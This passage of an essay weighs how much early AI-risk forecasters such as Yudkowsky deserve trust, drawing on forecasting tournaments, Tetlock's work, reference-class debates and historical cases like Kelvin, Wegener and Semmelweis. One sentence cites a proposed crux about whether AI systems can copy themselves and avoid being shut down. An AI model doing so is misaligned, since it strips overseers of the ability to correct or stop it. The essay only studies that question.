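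The main limitation is that the two sides mostly agreed about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. A worried and an unworried forecaster who give the same answers for 2024 get the same score, whichever of them is right about 2100. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. That would explain the pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the danger comes later.

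Yudkowsky and Hanson are a different case because they also disagreed about the medium term. The tournament doesn't show how much Hanson's better medium-term record should count when weighing his view on extinction. Its next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

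### Excuses and corrections

How forecasters respond to a miss is also evidence about their judgment. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock (1998) studied specialists in world politics whose forecasts he had collected years earlier. Those whose forecasts had failed seldom concluded that their theory was wrong. Some argued that they were almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power tended to think that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about the timing and that the event would still happen. Experts who liked simple, settled explanations relied on these defenses most.

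The defenses are sometimes true. The coup might well have succeeded with better planning, and some predicted events do happen late. But they are suspicious because people use them selectively, and an expert whose forecast came true rarely mentions that it was almost wrong.

Tetlock later measured how far experts changed their minds. He asked them in advance how likely an event would be if their own theory was right and how likely if a rival theory was right. Their answers implied how much confidence they should lose if their prediction was wrong. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance after a surprise, while "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved 19%. If a surprise should lower someone's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about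 74%. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

A few checks help to separate a defense from a legitimate correction:

1. Did the forecaster mention the complicating factor before anyone knew the result?
2. Do they examine their successes for luck as closely as they examine their failures?
3. Does the explanation lower their confidence, or commit them to a new prediction that could fail?
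4. Do they also revise other beliefs that depended on the same mistake?

Yudkowsky said during the debate that a takeoff lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument, so that statement passes the first check. His later claim that cleverer researchers would have needed far less computing power does worse. It is a version of "almost right", and it includes no date by which the cleverer methods should appear.

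Yudkowsky's decision to disown what he wrote before 2003 is a partial correction. Garfinkel notes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that when Yudkowsky writes about those years, he mainly explains why he took so long to see that making an AI safe would be hard, and doesn't discuss why he had been so confident about nanotechnology or about building an AI by 2010. Yudkowsky revised his plans, but Garfinkel found no sign that he trusted his own forecasts less.

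### How much should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

Garfinkel wrote his essay in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has often warned people not to defer to him. Garfinkel advised giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. His own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent.

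Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people underestimate how rare it is to be as original as Yudkowsky, who had worked out much of the case for AI risk before almost anyone else took it seriously. Ngo argued that a mixed track record is to be expected from someone doing such original work, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deference should mainly help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter much less.

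Ngo also saw a problem with rewarding calibration. Some people state what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust toward what everyone else thinks. The second group will look better calibrated but contribute less new information. If everyone defers to them, people are deferring to others who are themselves deferring.

Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker's probability estimates don't automatically deserve extra weight. His intended readers already took AI risk seriously, but they still needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

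Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that anyone who has to make decisions needs such numbers. One of his examples was a funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could cause extinction. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing such a pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000, so prevention loses nearly all its value. If the chance is 50%, it loses only half. Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand and did not insist on it, but his point holds for any estimate close to certainty.

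Ngo answered with a calculation about a hypothetical organization that would support Yudkowsky's work. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky might give them 90%, while Ngo gave them 10% and assumed for simplicity that all other researchers agreed with him. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight then uses roughly 0.1. Someone who defers to him substantially, while correcting for overconfidence, would do the following:

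- halve his 90%, which gives 0.45
- give this figure 30% of the weight: 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135
- give everyone else's 10% the other 70%: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- add the two: 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

So special deference makes the organization look about twice as valuable (0.205 compared with 0.1). Ngo considered this a small difference, given how uncertain such funding decisions are.

Ngo's small ratio depends on the 10% he started with. If everyone else gave the claims 1%, the same steps would produce 14.2% against 1%, a factor of 14. Shah made the more basic objection that the chance that someone is right is only part of what an action is worth. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the case for treating children for parasitic worms is correct, and another is 50% sure. Their estimates of the treatment's value may differ by more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good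 it does if it works. By Ngo's method, hardly any action could look more than ten times better than another.

Ngo then moved away from averaging probabilities. In July he set out his alternative in full in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He proposed working out what each worldview recommends and then dividing money or time among the recommendations. In one of his examples, a student is thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will probably get in but regret going, and another thinks the student would love it but has almost no chance of getting in. Suppose the first adviser gives a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both advisers' estimates then imply a 9% chance of getting in and being happy (0.9 × 0.1). Averaging their answers to each question first gives 50% for both, and so a 25% chance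 of success, which neither adviser believes. Averaging Yudkowsky's views with other people's one question at a time can go wrong in the same way.

This reply works better for choosing a plan than for estimating a risk. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe also requires a probability, and Yudkowsky's overconfidence is a direct reason against using his.

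Ngo accepts that it is hard to judge how good someone's past advice was, and that a record of predictions is often the best available substitute. He would give more credit for predictions that were new and pointed in the right direction than for precise calibration. By that standard, Yudkowsky gets credit where he was early and right, but not for his predictions about hardware and team size, which were wrong in direction as well as overconfident.

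## Which past forecasts should these be compared with?

No past set of forecasts is similar enough to the early AI risk writers' predictions to show how much to discount their arguments. Published hit rates for long-range predictions about technology range from 3% to 76%, depending on whose predictions people scored and how strictly. None of the scorers worked out how often forecasters who were wrong about the method were still right about the result, which is the rate needed to weigh Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments.

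### Learning from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed this would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

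The team had taken an *inside view*, reasoning from the details of its own plan. The expert's answer gave an *outside view*, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the share of them that ended a certain way is the *base rate*. To use this method, a forecaster chooses a class, checks how its cases turned out, and then moves the first guess toward the class average. Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of the method in 1979, and Kahneman returned to it with Dan Lovallo in 2003.

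How far to move an estimate from the team's guess toward the average for similar teams depends on how well such guesses have predicted results. Suppose the team's guess of 24 months deserves a fifth of the weight, and similar teams that finished took 102 months on average. The corrected estimate is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 102, or about 86 months, which is a little over seven years.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view because it is usually more realistic than the inside view, but warns that it can miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. Human extinction would be such an outcome.

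In principle, the same method could produce a discount for the early AI risk writers. One would collect old forecasts, separate those that were right about the mechanism from those that were wrong, and compare how often the predicted outcomes came true in each group. A single hit rate for the whole collection is not enough to set the discount. Suppose half the forecasts got the mechanism right and 45% of all the predicted outcomes came true. If the rate was 45% in both groups, a wrong mechanism would justify no discount. If it was 80% for the forecasts with the right mechanism and 10% for the rest, the discount should be severe.

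### One forecast, many classes

Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will kill everyone could be compared with past predictions about AI, past predictions of technological doom, warnings from other people who had studied their subject for decades, or his own earlier forecasts, including his expectation that nanotechnology would end the world by 2010. Each comparison suggests a different base rate.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, though many regard it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. So calling an estimate of AI risk a personal judgment does not avoid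 the problem.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. This works for estimating a dog's chance of having fleas, since there are plenty of dogs of any common breed. With extinction caused by AI, even a little narrowing leaves no resolved cases in the class. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post on this problem, points out that choosing a class already requires some idea of which events are similar. Two people who disagree about what AI is like will therefore choose different classes that reflect their disagreement.

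Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which past cases to use when they debated how fast AI would take off. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis". Christiano preferred comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess programs, which all improved gradually. Yudkowsky preferred nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane and the step from chimpanzees to humans. The post parodies this by arguing that AI will be slow like a turtle, because it has a metal case, and fast like a tiger, because it is dangerous. Yudkowsky had concluded by 2013 that such analogies contradict one another and that people should reason directly about how AI would improve itself, but he still used the chimpanzee comparison heavily.

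Knowing the purpose of the comparison makes the choice of past forecasts less arbitrary. A useful set would show whether forecasters who were wrong about *how* something would happen were also wrong about *whether* it would.

### Predictions of when AI would arrive

The most obvious comparison is with past predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Fifteen of those dated predictions had already failed. People joke that AI is always about twenty years away, and Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this, as 21 of 62 expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years away. They found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the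 forecaster's expected end of life.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so the same person could count as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another, as Kurzweil, I. J. Good and others did. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error. Armstrong then used groups that Grace's team had drawn up and found that researchers working specifically on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

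People who announce a date in public also seem to be more excited about AI than their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection with 65 predictions, compares public predictions with surveys of similar people, which gave dates about a decade later. Half the public predictions implied that AI would probably exist by 2037, which looks reasonable from 2026.

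The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they appear. All the forecasters were predicting when human-level AI would arrive, so every date before it arrives has to be wrong. We would see the same failures whether it arrives in 2030 or never. The forecasts were also scored only on timing, so they give good grounds for distrusting Yudkowsky's early dates but no information about whether someone with the wrong picture of AI can be right about its effects.

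### Long-range technology forecasts

A broader class of forecasts includes more whose outcomes are known. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Predictions count as "difficult" if they departed from the trends or accepted opinion of the time.

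| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

These hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. Counting those as misses lowers the three figures to 35%, 40% and 28%. Karnofsky thinks even a record this mediocre justifies taking long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He had already publicly argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer.

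Dan Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Kurzweil got 7% of his predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu also objected that Arb had graded a statement that something "may well" happen as clearly right, though no event could have proved it wrong. But he accepted that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists under stricter rules.

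Much of the disagreement about past forecasts comes from the rules used to score them. Volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's overall record between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

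Arb and Luu both scored these predictions on whether the predicted thing happened. Luu gave futurists credit even when a prediction came true for reasons they had not foreseen, and says a strict reading would have lowered the scores. So some forecasters correctly predicted that something would happen but were wrong about how, though Luu doesn't say how many.

A forecast can be right about an outcome but wrong about how it will come about, or right about a cause but wrong about its effect. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb marked this correct, and people can now do it, but mostly through cell towers and undersea cables. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

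Luu's finding about who did well is the closest thing to evidence on the main question. The futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially. In the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives, who understood the technology in detail, described the future of the internet with what Luu considers uncanny accuracy. This suggests that understanding the mechanism helps people predict outcomes, and that forecasts based on a wrong mechanism deserve somewhat less weight. However, Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, after every futurist on the list had done badly. Knowing that someone was right makes it easy to find signs of deep understanding in what they wrote.

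The old forecasts may not allow a better study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that could show how accurate such forecasts tend to be. Most were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. There was seldom a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also found that very few studies could show which factors made a forecast accurate. Nobody knows, therefore, how much one such factor, a correct picture of the mechanism, usually helps.

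### Failed predictions of doom

Skeptics often group AI risk arguments with past predictions that technology would destroy civilization. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces these predictions back to the years after the First World War. The politician Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that aircraft would do most of the damage. Bombers later destroyed whole cities, but European civilization survived, and Palladium estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War. Baldwin was right about the mechanism but wrong about the outcome, so his case doesn't show how predictions turn out when the forecaster is wrong about the mechanism, as Yudkowsky was about how AI would be built.

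The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Luu recounts that Ehrlich later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made predictions at all. Ehrlich was clearly wrong about whether mass starvation would happen, but he made the excuse that only the timing was wrong.

Other forecasts in this class are harder to score. Warnings that a nuclear war would end civilization are untested because there hasn't been such a war. Palladium dismisses the theory that smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter" because smoke from oil fires and wildfires did not behave as the models predicted, but many climate scientists still defend the theory. Smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer became less serious because governments and companies acted on the warnings, so it would be unfair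 to count those warnings as failed predictions.

Any list of past extinction forecasts will contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been, because nobody would be alive to record a success. This problem doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of witnesses, and they did not happen. Past forecasts therefore give some reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but we can't put a number on how much, because Palladium gives examples rather than a count.

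### Warnings that came true

Some people who warned about real technologies were wrong about how the harm would happen. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans would slowly destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported an enormous seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. No one's models had predicted it, because they left out the reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that it depended on. The chlorine did come from the chemicals Molina and Rowland had named, so their main conclusion was right even though they were wrong about an important part of the mechanism.

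H. G. Wells understood the science less well. His 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs that airmen dropped by hand and that kept exploding for days. Real ones explode in an instant. Wells was still right that people would build atomic weapons and destroy cities with them, though he imagined that the war would lead to a world government.

These cases show that a forecast can be right about the outcome and wrong about the mechanism, but not how often this happens, since people remember Wells because he was right. Estimating a base rate would also require the forgotten warnings from the same period, which no one seems to have collected.

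### Did skeptics foresee language models?

A poor record would count against the early AI risk writers if the people who disagreed with them had a better one. At least one famous skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, did have a good record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared him with the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI. The Dartmouth group included some of the best researchers of the day and hoped to make significant progress in a single summer. Dreyfus, an outsider, argued in the 1960s that their methods would run into serious trouble because much of human intelligence consists of skills that nobody can write down as rules. Armstrong and colleagues say that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure, but that Dreyfus was right.

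More recent doubters have done worse. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that language models made up facts and failed in strange ways. But ChatGPT came out eight months later, and models have since gone from answering questions to finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in early 2022 that a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, models were answering questions about this correctly.

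People can also doubt deep learning without doubting that AI is dangerous. LeCun doubts both, but Marcus, who doubts deep learning, has campaigned for strict regulation and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Hanson, who doubted the danger, did better than Yudkowsky on computing power but expected too much from Cyc and brain emulation. The superforecasters in the 169-person tournament gave low estimates of extinction risk and underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

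The few people who foresaw how much computing power would matter disagree about whether to worry. Around 2010, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, extrapolated from the growth of computing power and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In 2011 he called AI the greatest risk of the century. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei bet on ever larger language models at OpenAI before most researchers took the idea seriously. In 2023 all three signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

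The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton also stressed computing power early, and they are much more cheerful. Both expect machines to take over from humanity eventually, and both think people should welcome this. So they accept much of what Yudkowsky predicted and reject his view that it would be a disaster. (Sutton has also come to doubt that language models are the way to get there.)

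Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially when one can pick them with hindsight. Sutskever and Amodei also run AI companies, which gives them a reason to present AI as powerful. Still, the people who most accurately predicted how AI would be built don't generally dismiss the danger. If the early writers were afraid only because they got this wrong, one would expect those who predicted it better to be less afraid.

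Most people on both sides of the AI risk debate failed to foresee language models, and a shared miss can't favor either side. Suppose a writer is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of technology, and that 90% of good judges and 95% of poor ones would have missed language models. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a miss by a good judge divided by the probability of a miss by a poor one, is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Learning of the miss therefore lowers the chance that the writer is a good judge from 50% to 49%. If only 30% of good judges would have missed, the chance falls to 24%. In either case, the same correction applies to every critic who also missed, so it gives no reason to trust one over the other.

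A forecasting mistake that everyone made gives everyone a reason to be less certain, whether they put the chance of doom at 99% or 0.1%.

### Where two groups of forecasters started

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. For the study, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

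The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had told them. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer much about opinion in general from the size of the gap.

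The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different base rates. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make human extinction within decades very unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first.

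Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap came from these starting points, but some of their other results give an idea. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group). They disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

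The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The question also covered large falls in population and widespread misery, so it was easier to agree on than extinction. Even so, the choice of base rate seems to explain more of the disagreement about when AI might do terrible harm than of the disagreement about whether it ever will.

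The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. GPT-4 was already on sale at the time, so both groups knew how companies were building AI, but their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 150.

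## When can a conclusion survive a wrong mechanism?

A conclusion can survive a wrong mechanism if there were good reasons for it that didn't depend on the mechanism. Alfred Wegener was wrong about which forces move the continents, but matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic still gave him good reason to think the continents had moved. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from a wrong assumption about how heat travels inside the Earth, so his answer was wrong too.

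A conclusion can be related to a mechanism in three ways:

1. The mechanism is the only route to the conclusion.
2. The conclusion follows from a broader premise, and the mechanism is one example of how that premise could be true.
3. Separate evidence supports the conclusion, and the mechanism is an attempt to explain it.

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe an 80% chance if their mechanism is right. Separability is high if a broader premise or separate evidence would still lead them to give it 70% without the mechanism, and low if they would give it only 5%. Even when separability is low, refuting the mechanism removes one reason to expect the catastrophe without showing that it won't happen, so confidence should fall to whatever the other reasons support.

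### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Kelvin assumed that the Earth had solidified from molten rock at a uniform high temperature and had lost heat only by conduction ever since. In such a body, the cool outer layer thickens over time, so the temperature rises more and more gently with depth. Kelvin could therefore work backward from the rise near the surface to the age:

age = (*T* ÷ *G*)² ÷ (π × *κ*)

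*T* is the starting temperature, *G* is the rise in temperature with depth, and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used about 3,900°C for *T* and 36°C per kilometer for *G*. If *κ* is about 37 square meters a year, the age comes to roughly 100 million years. Allowing for measurement errors, Kelvin put it between 24 million and 400 million years, and he later preferred about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

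Kelvin's mistake was to treat the whole Earth as rigid. Better measurements would not have fixed this, since the same calculation with modern values gives 24 to 96 million years, according to *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007). In 1895 John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, modeled the Earth as a solid lid 50 kilometers thick over an interior that slowly flows and carries heat upward. With this model, the temperatures near the surface fit any age up to two or three billion years.

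Most geologists instead think Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, which physicists showed in 1903 to be a source of heat. But American Scientist points out that adding radioactive heat to his calculation hardly changes the answer. In 100 million years, conduction can bring up heat from only the outer 100 kilometers or so, which contain about 5% of the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust. Finding out which assumption a conclusion depends on requires changing the assumptions one at a time and redoing the derivation.

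One of Kelvin's less precise conclusions did survive. Many geologists of the early 19th century treated the Earth's age as unlimited. Kelvin argued from the conservation of energy that it had to be finite and that physics could help estimate it. His argument did not depend on a rigid interior, and geologists had accepted the conclusion by 1900. So a forecaster's exact claim may fail along with the mechanism while a vaguer version survives.

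### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass starvation also depended on its mechanism. He thought population had outrun food production, or that the "stork had passed the plow", in a phrase quoted by The Conversation. Others already held this view. In 2006 he told VOA that agricultural scientists had been warning him of famines that would kill hundreds of millions.

Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing, and it has more than doubled since 1968. But his conclusion also required food production to fall behind, and new crop varieties and farming methods prevented that. *The Real Population Bomb*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports that food production per person rose by more than a quarter in the next forty years. It also argues that none of the famines in those decades happened because the world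 was growing too little food.

Ehrlich later defended himself by saying that at least 200 million people had starved since he wrote the book. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, a hostile commentary, accepts that figure but replies that he had predicted something much worse. Chronic hunger was also already killing millions of people a year in 1968, so continued deaths from it are not evidence that population was about to outrun the food supply.

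### Light without the ether

Physicists of the 19th century thought that light was a vibration in the *ether*, an invisible material that filled all of space. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied that a small round disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot in the middle. This seemed very odd, but experimenters looked for the spot and found it. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan uses this as an example of a false theory's empirical success.

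The prediction outlasted the ether theory because it follows from the broader premise that light travels in waves. Waves passing the edge of the disc all travel the same distance to the center of the shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another, whatever is vibrating. Physicists later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field and kept Fresnel's equations for reflected light.

### Wegener and Semmelweis

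Wegener first presented his theory of continental drift in Frankfurt in 1912. He suggested that a "pole-fleeing" force from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon might move continents. Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics* reports that scientists calculated the rotational force and found it far too weak. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that the Earth was too rigid for continents to move through it at all. At a 1926 conference in New York, leading experts attacked every part of the evidence. Many of their criticisms were valid, especially those about the forces, according to Discover's *Continental Drift*.

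Wegener did not make his case for continental drift depend on the mechanisms he proposed. In 1929 he wrote that "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared", a line quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, and he predicted that a full explanation would take a long time. Arthur Holmes had already suggested a better explanation in 1928, that slow currents of hot rock in the mantle carry the continents along. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1950s and 1960s, after magnetic studies of rocks provided new evidence that the continents had moved.

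Wegener's critics had reasons to doubt that continents move. Every known force seemed too weak to move one, and geologists could also explain the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. But the critics were wrong to be confident that the Earth was rigid. According to American Scientist, if they had taken Perry's idea of a flowing interior seriously in 1895, they would have found it much harder to insist that continents cannot move. Wegener's theory also needed major changes. Geologists now think that continents ride on large moving plates rather than plowing through the rock beneath them.

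Ignaz Semmelweis had stronger evidence because he could test his conclusion directly. In the 1840s, childbed fever killed far more women in the First Division of Vienna's maternity hospital, where medical students trained, than in the Second, where midwives did. The philosopher Carl Hempel describes how Semmelweis ruled out overcrowding, because the Second Division was more crowded, and diet and general care, because they were the same in both. Even women who gave birth in the street on the way to the First Division died less often than its other patients.

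In 1847, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka cut a finger during an autopsy and died of what looked like the same disease. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers, and made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the students' patients fell from 12% to 2%, according to the BMJ.

Semmelweis blamed the deaths on decaying animal matter, but the cause was bacteria. The fall in deaths was still good evidence for hand washing, regardless of what was on the students' hands. But the details of the advice depended on the mechanism. If only corpses were dangerous, nobody would need to disinfect their hands between living patients. Semmelweis extended his theory to cover living patients after staff examined a woman with an infected tumor and many of the women they examined next died.

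Semmelweis could see within months whether handwashing reduced deaths. A prediction of human extinction cannot be tested this way, so any evidence for it that does not depend on the proposed mechanism has to come from smaller, earlier effects.

### Working parts and idle parts

Laudan listed a dozen theories that worked well for a time even though their central objects do not exist. Besides the ether, these objects include phlogiston, a substance burning materials supposedly released, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly made things hot. He guessed that for every highly successful theory whose objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose objects we don't. He was arguing against *scientific realism*, the view that the success of our best theories is a good reason to think they are roughly true.

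Laudan's argument partly supports separability because it shows that good predictions can come from a bad account of what the world contains, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions the source of his six-to-one ratio and notes that his examples were not a random sample. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a larger collection and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them. That figure may be too low, since scientists have had less time to find reasons to reject the newer theories.

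Even an accurate count of successful theories that turned out false could mislead. Suppose one theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed, and 5% of false theories succeed by luck. Among 50 theories, one true theory and about two and a half false ones will succeed. Most successful theories are then false, yet success raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered Laudan in the 1990s by dividing theories into parts. They argued that a successful prediction supports only the parts that helped produce it, which Kitcher called "working", and not the idle ones. On this view, the success of Fresnel's theory supported his claims about waves much more than his claims about a material ether.

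Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have since refined the test so that an assumption gets no credit if it contributed only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough by itself. "Light is a wave in a material ether" implies "light is a wave", which is enough to predict the bright spot. Kelvin's estimate that the Earth is 100 million years old can't be defended this way, because the weaker claim that the Earth loses heat somehow is compatible with almost any age.

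Vickers himself worries that the weakening might not stop until only the mathematics is left. Forecasts have a similar problem, because their defenders can nearly always retreat to a premise so vague that no mistake about the mechanism could refute it, such as "powerful technologies can be dangerous". A premise that weak no longer supports a confident prediction of catastrophe. Some critics doubt that the test works even for science. Dana Tulodziecki argues that it cannot account for the successes of the 19th-century theory that "miasma", or foul air from decaying matter, caused disease.

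Kitcher and Psillos also had successful predictions to work with. An argument for a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no comparable success, so its "working parts" are just the premises it needs. Identifying those premises shows what the argument depends on, but not whether they are true.

### Hindsight and unconceived alternatives

Once everyone knows that part of a theory was false, it is easy to say that part contributed nothing to the theory's success. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that people use today's science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful. The two lists will then match whether or not the true parts were responsible for the success. Psillos replied that people can often identify the source of a theory's success without knowing the later theory. For example, astronomers knew before Einstein that Newton's law of gravity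 explained most of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory then had to recover that result and explain the rest.

Scientists have often been poor judges of which parts of their own theories were essential. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, gives three examples:

- James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy traveling between bodies must pass through a material medium. His equations work without one.
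- August Weismann argued that cells could develop differently only if each received different hereditary material. In fact, nearly all of a person's cells carry the same DNA.
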